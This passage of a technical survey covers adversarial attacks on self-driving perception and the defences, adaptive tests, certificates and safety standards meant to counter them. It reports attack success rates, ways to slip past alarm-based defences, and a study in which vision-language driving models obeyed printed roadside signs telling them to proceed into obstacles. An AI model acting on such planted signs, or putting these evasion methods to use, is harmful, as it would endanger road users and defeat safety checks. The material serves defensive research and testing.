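This is the most direct evidence that false distances can cause crashes, but the rates probably don't apply to a robotaxi. The simulated vehicle was a customised racing car, and Zheng and colleagues report no second sensor correcting the distance. They also compared the attack with normal driving rather than with the same objects in random places.

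### Size of the error or how long it lasts

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, from December 2025, concludes that how consistently a false object persists affects safety controllers more than position errors alone do, which suggests that testers should worry less about position. Its simulated vehicle had adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake that acted when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. Briefly losing sight of the car ahead led to collisions in 27% of highway runs.

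A 20% overestimate of distance did less harm: it delayed braking by 0.5 seconds on average, and the time to collision fell below one second in 19% of runs. False objects caused emergency braking in 42% of highway runs, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the object had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When a real object flickered in and out of view, the vehicle repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52% of runs, even when each error was small.

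These results show that timing matters, but they don't show that position is unimportant. The study inserted errors directly into the detector's output and compared the complete loss of a car with a moderate distance error. A worked example shows why that comparison favours the study's conclusion.

Suppose an attack makes a stopped car look 20% further away throughout the approach. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h and planning to brake at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 m to stop, so it starts braking when the car appears to be 16.1 m away but is actually 16.1/1.2 = 13.4 m away. Braking starts 2.7 m late, and by the earlier late-braking formula the vehicle hits the car at √(2 × 6 × 2.7) = 5.7 m/s, or about 20 km/h.

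At 8 m/s² the vehicle would need only 12.1 m to stop, so it avoids the crash if it replans with harder braking within 0.4 seconds of first braking. A planner that only recalculates from the false distance always has about 17% less room than it calculates, so it increases its braking too gradually. It reaches 8 m/s² with 2.4 m left and still hits the car at about 10 km/h. Something other than the false distance has to trigger the harder braking.

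An emergency brake might decide when to act by dividing distance by closing speed. If the distance is 20% too high and the tracker calculates speed from the same false positions, the closing speed is also 20% too high and the two errors cancel. With a threshold of 1.2 seconds, the brake would act at the correct distance of 16.7 m, just in time. A constant 10 m error doesn't cancel, because it leaves the closing speed unchanged, so the brake would act only 6.7 m from the car.

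The next table repeats the 20% example at other speeds, assuming that the planner treats the car as stationary and has no emergency brake.

| Speed | Distance needed at 6 m/s² | Braking starts late by | Impact speed | Time left to switch to 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 1.0 m | 12 km/h | 0.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 2.7 m | 20 km/h | 0.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 41.2 m | 6.9 m | 33 km/h | 0.7 s |
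| 100 km/h | 64.3 m | 10.7 m | 41 km/h | 0.8 s |

A constant percentage error removes the same share of the stopping distance at every speed, so the impact speed is always 41% of the starting speed. A tester who tries only town speeds would see mild collisions and could miss the severe ones at higher speeds.

Duration matters in a different way. Suppose the error ends some time after the vehicle should have started braking, and the vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s² straight away. From 50 km/h, the impact speeds are:

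| Error continues for | Car 20% too far away | Car 10 m too far away | Car not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 15 km/h | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 20 km/h | 21 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 20 km/h | 33 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 20 km/h | 39 km/h | 46 km/h |

All three errors have the same effect at first. After that, the size of a position error limits how long it can delay braking, whereas a missing car delays braking for as long as it stays missing. A study that compares a 20% position error with a missing car will therefore find that the duration of the error matters more, while one that compares position errors of 5% and 50% over the same long period will find that the size matters more.

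Even a large error can be harmless, depending on when it occurs. In the example, the 20% error at 50 km/h causes late braking only if it is present during the 0.2 seconds in which the vehicle should start to brake, which is about two frames at ten frames per second. An attacker can't easily pick those frames, so they have to keep the error going for most of the approach.

Small position errors can also be dangerous if they stay in the same direction, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues on data shared between vehicles. In the worst case in their closed-loop tests, the attack shifted a car's apparent position by at most 0.5 m, yet the victim vehicle was still driving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before a collision.

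*MirrorGuard* gives evidence that false lidar points may have no effect on driving unless they become a lasting track. All 88 stop messages in its attacked drives at one mirror angle referred to a false track. As the vehicle came closer, the visible part of the false car shrank and the detector's confidence fell below its threshold. The tracker then deleted the false car's track, although the lidar was still recording 104 to 278 false points per scan.

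A tester should therefore vary the size and duration of the error together, for example with errors of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% lasting 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 seconds, and start each error at several points in the approach. The tester can then compare the combinations that cause a collision with the errors that real attacks produced in the camera, lidar and fusion tests.

### Tests on production vehicles

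A simulation may leave out a feature that blocks an attack in a real car. The largest test on production vehicles found such a feature, though the test covered traffic signs, not the positions of road users. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried previously published sticker attacks on four car models from leading US brands. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the model used to design the sticker, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

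One likely reason is that the cars store a sign's type and location until they have passed it. A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, its overall chance of success is pⁿ, which is 36% for p = 0.95 and n = 20. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so its overall chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 64% for p = 0.05 and n = 20. Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less once they accounted for this memory.

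An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one production car in real driving.

We can learn little from these results about attacks that shift a car's detected position. Software can safely remember where a stop sign is because the sign doesn't move, but it has to keep updating the position of a car ahead, which may move at any time. Memory could even make a false position last longer. The tested functions also mostly inform a driver, whereas a robotaxi has more sensors and acts on their data. The results do show that an attack's high success rate against a research model does not reliably predict its success against a production car, and that a low average success rate can hide one car model that fails every time.

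No study described here has measured both a position error in a production vehicle and its effect on the vehicle's own braking or steering. A developer can do this on a closed track, starting at low speed, with a soft dummy car, a reference sensor to record the true distance and a safety driver who can take over.

### When the driving model has no boxes

An end-to-end model may have no box to displace, but an attacker can try to change its planned path directly. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack on four recent planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and pick the highest-scoring one. The attack only has to raise the score of a dangerous path slightly above that of a safe one. Its loss rewards paths that go too far forward, drift sideways or brake suddenly, and does not need the true positions of other cars.

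The white-box attack changed each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and left the other cameras' images unchanged. Collision rates reached 26% to 51%, depending on the planner. The attack ran on NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, so the vehicle couldn't recover in later frames as it could in a closed-loop test. Some planners had learned to predict collisions as part of the score, but this didn't protect them because the predictions came from the same attacked image features.

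Vision-language models, which interpret images and produce text, can also follow instructions that they read in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with printed signs. They ran DriveLM, a system that answers questions about a street scene before choosing an action, with two general-purpose models. On images they hadn't used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. For InternVL, an open model, the signs raised the rate from 33% to 51%, so much of its apparent failure rate was unrelated to the attack.

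Burbano and colleagues then put a second small robotic car in front of a camera-equipped one, so the model should have chosen to stop. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4% of tests without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside the route. In one case, its written explanation included both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign as a reason to proceed. A perfect estimate of the obstacle's position wouldn't have helped, because the model had already detected the obstacle. However, these tests used general-purpose models on a small robot, and didn't include a road car or a model trained to ignore such signs.

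Driving models can also be sensitive to text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which generate written reasoning and a planned path, in closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes. They added spelling mistakes, odd capital letters or scrambled words to the text input without changing the camera images. This made the vehicle deviate from its normal path in up to 72% of drives. An attacker at the roadside would need access to the text input, and simple filtering reduced the attack's effect considerably. But changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, so a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the vehicle will drive sensibly.

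Some end-to-end systems still depend on a position estimate. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to end-to-end driving, but keeps using openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead to control speed. An attack that makes that vehicle look further away could therefore delay braking. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses object detection to reject planned paths that would probably cause a collision. This could block some attacks on the path scores, but an attacker who also shifted a car's detected position might get a dangerous path past the check.

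End-to-end driving therefore adds new targets without reliably removing the old one. A tester can measure how sensitive an end-to-end system is to false distances even without boxes. In a simulator, the tester drives the vehicle towards a stopped car many times, with and without the attack, and records the true distance at which braking starts. If the attack moves that point from 16.1 m to 13.4 m at 50 km/h, it has delayed braking as much as a 20% distance error would in the worked example. This allows a direct comparison with a system that uses boxes, but it doesn't show that the model misjudged the distance, since the model may have followed a sign or chosen a different path for another reason.

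## Choosing defences and checking that they hold

Training the network on attacked images is the defence with the best measured effect on false distances. In one digital test, it cut the average distance error for an attacked car from 6.08 m to 0.25 m and barely affected accuracy on normal images. But it protects less well against attacks stronger than those in the training data, and it does nothing against a laser aimed at the lidar. A developer therefore needs several defences, and has to test each one against an attacker who knows about it.

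### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, together with the correct answers. Yan and Yin give its objective as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, θ its weights, x an image, y the correct answer and δ a change to the image no larger than ε. L is the loss, which for distance could be the error in metres, and E is the average over the training data. Training alternates between the inner and outer parts of the formula. The inner part is an attack, usually PGD, which searches for the most harmful change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

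Many depth networks learn from video or stereo images without measured distances, so there are no correct distances to use in adversarial training. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, train networks against attacks without them. Their program pastes a car into two street images taken from slightly different positions, then alters the car in the first image so that the network overestimates its distance. It uses the network's estimate to work out where each pixel of the first image should appear in the second, and rebuilds the first image from those pixels. A wrong estimate distorts the rebuilt car, so the program adjusts the network to reduce the distortion.

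They trained two versions of Monodepth2 this way. They trained one on changes of any size to a tenth of the car's pixels, which resembles a patch, and the other on changes to every pixel, limited to 10% of the brightness range. The table gives the average depth error in metres for a car placed 5 to 30 m away.

| Attack on the car | Original network | Trained on large changes to few pixels | Trained on small changes to all pixels |
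|---|---|---|---|
| Patch covering a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Any change to a tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Any change to a third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
| All pixels, up to 10% of the range | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| All pixels, up to 20% of the range | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 |

The two versions performed equally well against the patch. But when the attack could change a third of the pixels, the version trained on small changes had an error eight times as large as the other's. Both had errors of more than 3 m when the attack was twice as strong as the small changes used in training. For comparison, a vehicle with just enough room to stop must start braking no more than 0.64 m late to keep the impact speed below 10 km/h.

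The patch-like training raised the average error on normal KITTI images from 2.125 to 2.16 m. It took about ten hours on one graphics processor and adds no delay on the road, because the network stays the same size. But a version based on contrastive learning, which teaches a network to process normal and attacked images alike, raised the error on normal images by more than a metre and did worse than the original network against some attacks.

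*Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, shows it working on a real moving car. A printed patch had made a hole in the car's depth map, and the hardened network filled it in. Neither result covers cars 50 to 80 m away, where the geometry makes errors largest.

There is less evidence for BEV detectors. To harden BEVDet, Li and colleagues replaced 10% of its training data with images altered by PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then tested it with patterned objects rendered into the scene. Faint noise doesn't look much like a boldly coloured cylinder, so a developer worried about adversarial patches and objects should include them in the training scenes. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adversarial training data for lidar detectors too.

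### Covering suspicious parts of the input

A patch defence finds the altered region and covers it before the detector runs. One way to find the region is to train a second network to recognise patches. Another is to cover each part of the car in turn, rerun the detector and see whether the estimated distance jumps. Cheng and colleagues mention a related defence for depth networks, which masks the pixels that a second network rates as unimportant.

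Covering each part in turn takes time because each position needs a separate run. Suppose a patch takes up a third of the car's width and a third of its height. A grey window half as wide and half as high as the car, moved in steps of a sixth of the car's width or height, will cover the whole patch in at least one of 16 positions. If each run takes 20 ms and the runs happen one after another, the check takes 0.32 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 4.4 m. Doing the runs in parallel would be faster but would need more computing power.

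Each window also hides a quarter of the car, which may change the estimated distance even when there is no patch. The depth network that van Dijk and de Croon studied needed a strong edge where an object met the road, so covering that edge could cause a false alarm. The developer has to measure how much the estimate changes without a patch, then set the threshold above that.

Patterns that look ordinary are harder to find. Wang and colleagues report that their asphalt-like road posters are harder to detect and defend against than earlier ones. Roadside ladders and bins can also shift a car's estimated distance, but they are real objects that the vehicle may need to avoid. It is therefore safer to use a masked image only to estimate distance a second time, and never to delete an object because it disappears when part of the image is covered.

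Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari list several similar filters for lidar, including dropping points at random, removing points unusually far from their neighbours, and removing the points with the most influence on the detector. An attacker can get past the filter for isolated points by keeping false points close together. Random dropping is risky for distant objects because a car at 100 m may have only a dozen points, and losing half of them could hide it from the detector even without an attack.

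### Checking boxes against geometry and motion

Simple geometry can show whether the distance of a detector's box is plausible. A box that is too far away and too big can match the car's outline in the image, so checking its size in the image isn't enough. A second check uses the point where the car meets the road. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, that point should be 37.5 pixels below the horizon at 50 m and 34 pixels below it at 55 m.

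The check needs some tolerance, because braking tilts the camera and roads aren't perfectly flat. With a tolerance of three pixels, it would catch a car placed too far away by more than 0.7 m at a true distance of 20 m, 4.3 m at 50 m or 12 m at 80 m. This makes it useful in town but weak on a motorway. An attacker could also disturb the visible edge between the car and the road.

Motion gives another estimate, and this one doesn't depend on the car's real size. If the vehicle gets s metres closer while the car's height in the image grows from h₁ to h₂ pixels, the distance at the start was

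Z = s · h₂ / (h₂ − h₁)

At 50 km/h, a vehicle approaching a stopped car 50 m away covers 13.9 m in one second, and the car's height in the image grows from 37.5 to 52 pixels. A one-pixel error in the second height changes the calculated distance by less than 3 m. After half a second, the same error changes it by 6 to 9 m, so the check takes time. If the car ahead is moving, the vehicle also needs the closing speed, which radar can measure directly.

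These checks work best when the attack changes the network's depth estimate but not the car's outline in the image. They can't help when the attack hides a car, because there is no box to check. Comparing the box with lidar or radar data can catch more attacks, though a specially shaped object can mislead two sensors at once.

Lidar data allow a different check. A solid object blocks the laser, so it should leave an empty shadow behind it. CARLO, one of the methods that Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari describe, uses this to reject false objects. If the lidar records points where a supposed car's shadow should be, the car probably isn't there.

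According to a survey by Guesmi and Shafique, earlier lidar defences didn't stop an attack that uses very close echoes to make real points disappear. The attack's developers then proposed looking for shadows with no object in front of them, and for directions from which too few points return, and reported high detection rates. But another attack in the survey creates artificial shadows to make a detector report false objects, so a shadow alone is poor evidence that an object is real. In simulation, this second attack succeeded every time against PointPillars on flat ground and 58% of the time on average in urban scenes.

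### Comparing data from several vehicles

A laser aimed at one vehicle's lidar usually leaves other vehicles' scans unchanged. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this to detect false and missing objects. For each object, the system calculates the area that the object and its shadow cover on the ground. It compares this area with neighbouring vehicles' scans and identifies which kind of attack would explain any mismatch. It then passes the corrected area to a controller that keeps the vehicle out of it.

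The system identified each type of attack correctly in the CARLA simulator. It assumes that at most one attack happens at a time, that a neighbouring vehicle can see the relevant area, and that neighbours are honest. A vehicle that sends false data can cause the same problem that sharing was meant to solve.

Zhang and colleagues developed PoseGuard to defend against such senders. They were responding to their own attack on shared data, which shifts a nearby car's apparent position by no more than 0.5 m per frame. Earlier checks missed these shifts because they looked for large disagreements or averaged over the whole scene. The attack changes less than 0.3% of the roughly 140,000 locations in the shared feature map, so the average hardly changes.

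PoseGuard works in three steps:

1. Select the cars whose position could affect the vehicle's path.
2. Compare each car's box based on shared data with the box from the vehicle's own sensors, and keep only the cars for which they disagree.
3. For each remaining car, compare the features that the different vehicles supplied for that small area, and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

With the alarm set to go off in 5% of normal cases, PoseGuard detected 80% of the small shifts for one detector on simulated data, compared with 11% for the best earlier method. It detected 58% to 77% for two other detectors and 49% on data from real roads. These tests used only the third step, which took less than 5 ms on a server.

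A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a vehicle. At ten frames per second, it would mean one false alarm every two seconds for each car that reached the third step, though the first two steps should remove most cars. PoseGuard also doesn't restore the correct position. The simplest response to an alarm would be to ignore the shared data and rely on the vehicle's own sensors, but the vehicle would then miss any object that only other vehicles can see.

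### Leaving more room to brake

A planner can compensate for a false distance by leaving enough room. If tests show that attacks can make a car look up to 20% too far away, the planner can multiply its stopping distance by 1.2. At 100 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², it would start braking when the car appeared to be 77 m away instead of 64 m. Without an attack, this means braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6, which is a minor drawback.

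Larger errors require much wider margins. To allow for a threefold error, like those from the digital attack on depth maps, a vehicle at 100 km/h would have to start braking at 2 m/s² when it is 193 m from every stopped car. Wider margins also don't help when an attack hides a car, and they make false objects more disruptive, because a false car beside the lane is more likely to fall inside the margin.

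The planner could widen its margin only when a car's position is uncertain. Disagreement between independent distance estimates is better evidence of uncertainty than the detector's own confidence, which can be high even when the distance is badly wrong. If the detector's box puts the car at 60 m but an estimate from the point where the car meets the road puts it at 50 m, the planner can brake for the nearer position. An attacker could exploit this rule by making a car look too close, so the developer should also test for unnecessary hard braking.

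The margin should account for errors measured under attack as well as sensor noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues enlarge each occupied area by the lidar's noise plus the largest gap between neighbouring points. At 50 m, beams 0.4 degrees apart leave gaps of about 0.35 m. A margin of that size allows for the parts of an object that fall between beams, but not for a car whose estimated position is wrong by several metres.

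### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. For a defence that raises an alarm, the tester can search for the change that maximises

(predicted distance − true distance) − λ · max(0, A − τ)

Here A is the alarm score, τ the score at which the alarm goes off, and λ the weight of the penalty. The search can move the car freely until the alarm would go off. The tester repeats the search with several values of λ and reports the largest displacement, in metres, that raised no alarm. This distance is more useful to a planner than a detection rate.

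Some defences hide the gradient that PGD needs. Masking, for example, either covers a pixel or doesn't, so a small change to the image often has no effect on the mask. The tester can replace this step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the tester should average the gradient over many of them. Without these adjustments, the attack may fail only because the search has stalled.

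PoseGuard mainly detects amplification, the step in which the attacker multiplies the false features by two or three so that they outweigh the features from honest vehicles. When the attacker skipped this step, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of the attacks in simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The unamplified attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of single-frame tests, compared with 75% to 94% for the full attack. Zhang and colleagues present this as a trade-off for the attacker, but many attackers would accept a lower success rate to avoid detection.

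Li and colleagues' test of their hardened BEVDet was not adaptive, because they had optimised the patterned object on the ordinary version. A hardened detector that passes such a test resists an old attack, but a new object designed for the hardened detector may still work.

Testers should leave out objects that the detector missed before the attack, so that ordinary misses don't make the attack look stronger. Chandorkar and colleagues do this, and count an object as lost if the detector's confidence in it falls below 0.15. Testers should also run the defence on normal drives, since a detector that rejects every doubtful object would block many false cars but also miss many real ones.

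### What a certificate guarantees

Even an adaptive test can miss the strongest attack. Certified robustness gives a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can move the output beyond a stated bound. Randomised smoothing is the most practical method for large networks. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and averages the predicted distances. A small change to the image hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't alter the average much.

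Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show how to calculate the limit for any predicted number. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network's predictions for the noisy copies have variance C, the average can't move by more than ε as long as the change to the image is smaller than

R = σ √( ln(1 + ε²/C) )

R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

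The bound ε is only useful for braking if it is smaller than the planner's spare distance. For a vehicle with just enough room to stop, that means about 0.64 m. A vehicle that keeps 5 m in reserve could accept a bound of 5 m. The spare distance must also cover ordinary error, because the certificate only limits how far the estimate can move from the network's normal prediction, which may already be wrong. A tight bound on position also doesn't rule out a false speed, as the attack on shared data showed.

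If σ is 0.25, the predicted distances vary with a standard deviation of 1 m, and ε is 0.64 m, then R is about 0.15. A 14-by-14-pixel patch that changes each colour value by half the brightness range makes a change of size 12, about 80 times R. Limits on pixel change therefore don't cover a printed poster or patch, which changes a small area by a large amount. Raising σ enough to cover it would add so much noise that it would obscure the image.

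Zhang and Frank tested their method on the angle of handwritten digits and the age of faces, not on distance. Their strongest version also uses the gradient of the averaged prediction. For digits, it certified that the angle would stay within 10 degrees for changes up to 0.21 on average, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method. The certificates were conservative, since PGD typically needed a change 3.4 times as large as the certified limit to break the tolerance. But in two of 100 images, PGD broke it with a change within the limit. This can happen because the method estimates C and the gradient from a finite number of noisy copies, so in practice the proof holds only with a stated statistical confidence.

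*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest published certificate for 3D boxes, and the first for detectors that combine cameras and lidar. It takes the median of each box value over the noisy copies instead of the average, a method called median smoothing that *Detection as Regression* (2020) introduced for object detection. If an attack changes the input by no more than σ, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original predictions. If those percentiles are 48 and 52 m, the attack can't move the car's estimated distance outside that range.

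In the CARLA simulator, Huang and colleagues certified detection of the car ahead in 100% of cases when it rotated within a set range, and reported a certified IoU score of 53.23%. An IoU guarantee of 0.5 would still allow the detector to place a 4.5 m car 1.5 m too far away. The certificates cover changes in the car's rotation or distance, but not a patch on the car. They also depend on an assumption about how smoothly the sensor data change between tested positions, which the researchers checked by experiment.

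Smoothing is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification its main weakness. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies per face, which at ten frames per second would mean 50,000 network runs a second for each camera. A developer could calculate certificates in advance for recorded scenes, but they would apply only if the vehicle also used smoothing on the road. The noise also reduces normal accuracy, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found this trade-off inherent. For now, certificates are more useful for comparing networks than for deciding how much room a vehicle needs.

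### Which defence fits which attack

The table combines measured results with what follows from how each defence works.

| Defence | Hiding | Creation | Displacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Can help if training includes hidden objects | Can help if training includes false objects | Error cut from 6.08 to 0.25 m in one test | Attacks stronger than or unlike the training data |
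| Patch masking | Can reveal a car hidden by a patch | Can remove a false car caused by a patch | Gives a second distance estimate | Patterns that look like road, and real objects |
| Road-contact and motion checks | No box to check | Can reject some implausible objects | Catch large errors, best at short range | Small errors at long range |
| Lidar shadow checks | Can reveal missing points | Can reject objects that block no light | Little help with small shifts | Artificial shadows |
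| Comparison between vehicles | Works if another vehicle sees the object | Works if another vehicle sees the empty space | 80% of small shifts detected in one test | Dishonest senders who adapt |
| Wider braking margins | No help | Can cause more unnecessary braking | Cover errors up to the size of the margin | Large errors need impractical margins |
| Certified smoothing | Covers small input changes | Covers small input changes | Can give a bound in metres | Patches and posters exceed the limit |

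## Building the safety case for perception

After testing a vehicle and adding defences, a developer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Deliberate attacks are hard to cover in a safety case because the main safety standards leave them to a separate security standard, and because statistical limits on the risk from chance events don't apply to an attacker who picks the worst conditions.

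### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the vehicle stops for a stationary car in its lane". Evidence is a test result, calculation or record, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. If a detector placed a dummy car within 1 m of its true position in 500 track runs, the argument has to include reasons why 1 m is accurate enough and why the runs resemble real traffic.

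*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to lay out a safety case, Claims-Argument-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation. The second is a diagram that breaks a safety goal into smaller goals until evidence supports each one. A newer method, Assurance 2.0, adds defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. The developer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

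One defeater for the track runs is that they all used the same dummy car. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to standard test targets but not to pedestrians who look different from them.

### What each standard contributes

Suppose a vehicle places a stopped car 10 m too far away. Which standard applies depends on the cause.

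If a damaged cable corrupts the lidar data, the error falls under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the driving situation arises and how easily someone could prevent the harm. They combine these ratings into a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest engineering. Failing to brake for a stopped car could kill someone, the situation is common, and a driverless vehicle has nobody to take over, so the hazard would get a D.

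Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that a component with this lowest rating can be dangerous even without a fault. In their example, perception software wrongly judges a road suitable for hands-off driving, and the driver lets go of the wheel.

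ISO 26262 also expects developers to fix every error they find, which doesn't work for perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that the vehicle must locate any pedestrian within 50 m with a lengthwise error of at most 1 m. Developers can make violations rarer, but no current system can meet the rule with certainty.

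If low sun caused the error and every part worked as designed, the error falls under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Its aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Werling and colleagues criticise the standard for being vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into a limit for one component, such as a maximum position error in metres.

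If the training data contained too few cars of that type, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the data, training, testing and monitoring of AI in road vehicles. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that the developer already has a limit for the AI component, so it doesn't supply the missing number either.

An error that someone causes on purpose falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. The standard requires developers to list what needs protecting, describe how an attacker could harm it, rate the harm and feasibility of each attack, and decide what to do about each one.

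UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the safety case as a whole. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), the standard names adversarial vulnerability as a problem and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A safety case that follows UL 4600 is therefore a natural place to address attacks as part of the main argument.

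AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the machine-learning part of the safety case. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it on data that had no influence on training, and testing it in the complete system. Each stage ends with its own argument. Chen and colleagues point out that AMLAS relies heavily on manual work and doesn't fully cover systems that keep learning after release.

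### One weakness filed in two places

A bin beside the road can make a camera network misjudge the distance of a nearby car. The error is a SOTIF matter if a resident put the bin there on collection day and a security matter if an attacker put it in the same place, even though the image, the error and any crash would be identical.

Dividing the work this way can leave nobody responsible for the bin. The safety team may leave it out because deliberate attacks are outside its standard, and the security team may concentrate on networks and software updates and treat the detector's accuracy as a safety problem. Werling and colleagues see a risk of such gaps at the boundaries between standards.

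The two standards also treat probability differently. A SOTIF analysis can accept a dangerous scenario if it is rare enough. But an attacker who knows about a dangerous arrangement of objects can set it up repeatedly, even if it would occur by chance at only one in ten million junctions.

Researchers disagree about where adversarial inputs belong. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, read SOTIF as excluding hostile attacks, whereas Yan and Yin devote a section of their survey to how adversarial examples relate to it. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint analysis, because the same sensitivity to small changes causes accidents and enables attacks. A developer can do this by recording natural and deliberate causes in a single list of hazards. When an attack succeeds, the safety team can then check whether ordinary objects, dirt or light have a similar effect.

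### Rating the threats

Pavlitska and colleagues rated attacks on camera perception by impact and feasibility. They rated a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as high impact and medium feasibility, because the attacker has to get close, and judged the overall risk to be high. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on incident data.

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) scores each threat by averaging its ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Adversarial visual input scored 3.8 and faking a sensor's identity scored 3. The visual attack scored lower for damage but higher for affected users (4 against 1), so the ranking depends mostly on how many people an attack could reach.

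Published attacks are hard to compare because researchers assume very different attackers. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers and found that these differences affected how feasible and how harmful the attacks seemed.

The next table rates the main attacks on a robotaxi that has cameras and lidar. The ratings are judgements based on published tests, and a developer should replace them with results for its own vehicle.

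| Attack | What the attacker needs | Feasibility | Possible harm | Vehicles exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects beside the road | A placement that works, found on a similar model | Medium | Medium if lidar corrects the distance | All that pass |
| Printed patch or poster | A copy of the model, or a pattern that transfers | Low to medium | Medium if lidar corrects the distance | All that pass |
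| Laser that floods the lidar | Optical equipment and accurate aiming | Medium | High, since it can hide a pedestrian | Those in the beam |
| Object shaped to mislead both sensors | Full access to both detectors | Low | High | All that pass |
| Scratched lens | A moment beside the vehicle | Medium | Medium | One |
| Delayed or false data inside the vehicle | Access to its internal network | Low | High | One, or many if the access is remote |

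None of the studies described here documents a malicious attack that made a vehicle mislocate or fail to detect a road user on a public road. Researchers ran the physical tests, often on closed roads. People do interfere with robotaxis, but by simpler means. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. If an attack shifted a car's estimated position, the self-driving vehicle's records would show a correctly labelled car at a plausible distance, and investigators might blame ordinary detector error. To recognise the attack, they would need the raw sensor data and a reason to examine the scene for an unusual object.

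### Rare attacks and shared weaknesses

We can reasonably expect such attacks to remain rare. Optimised patterns often fail on models they weren't designed for, and in the largest test of sign stickers on production cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. An attacker also has to be near the road and risks being seen. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as dropping a heavy object from a bridge.

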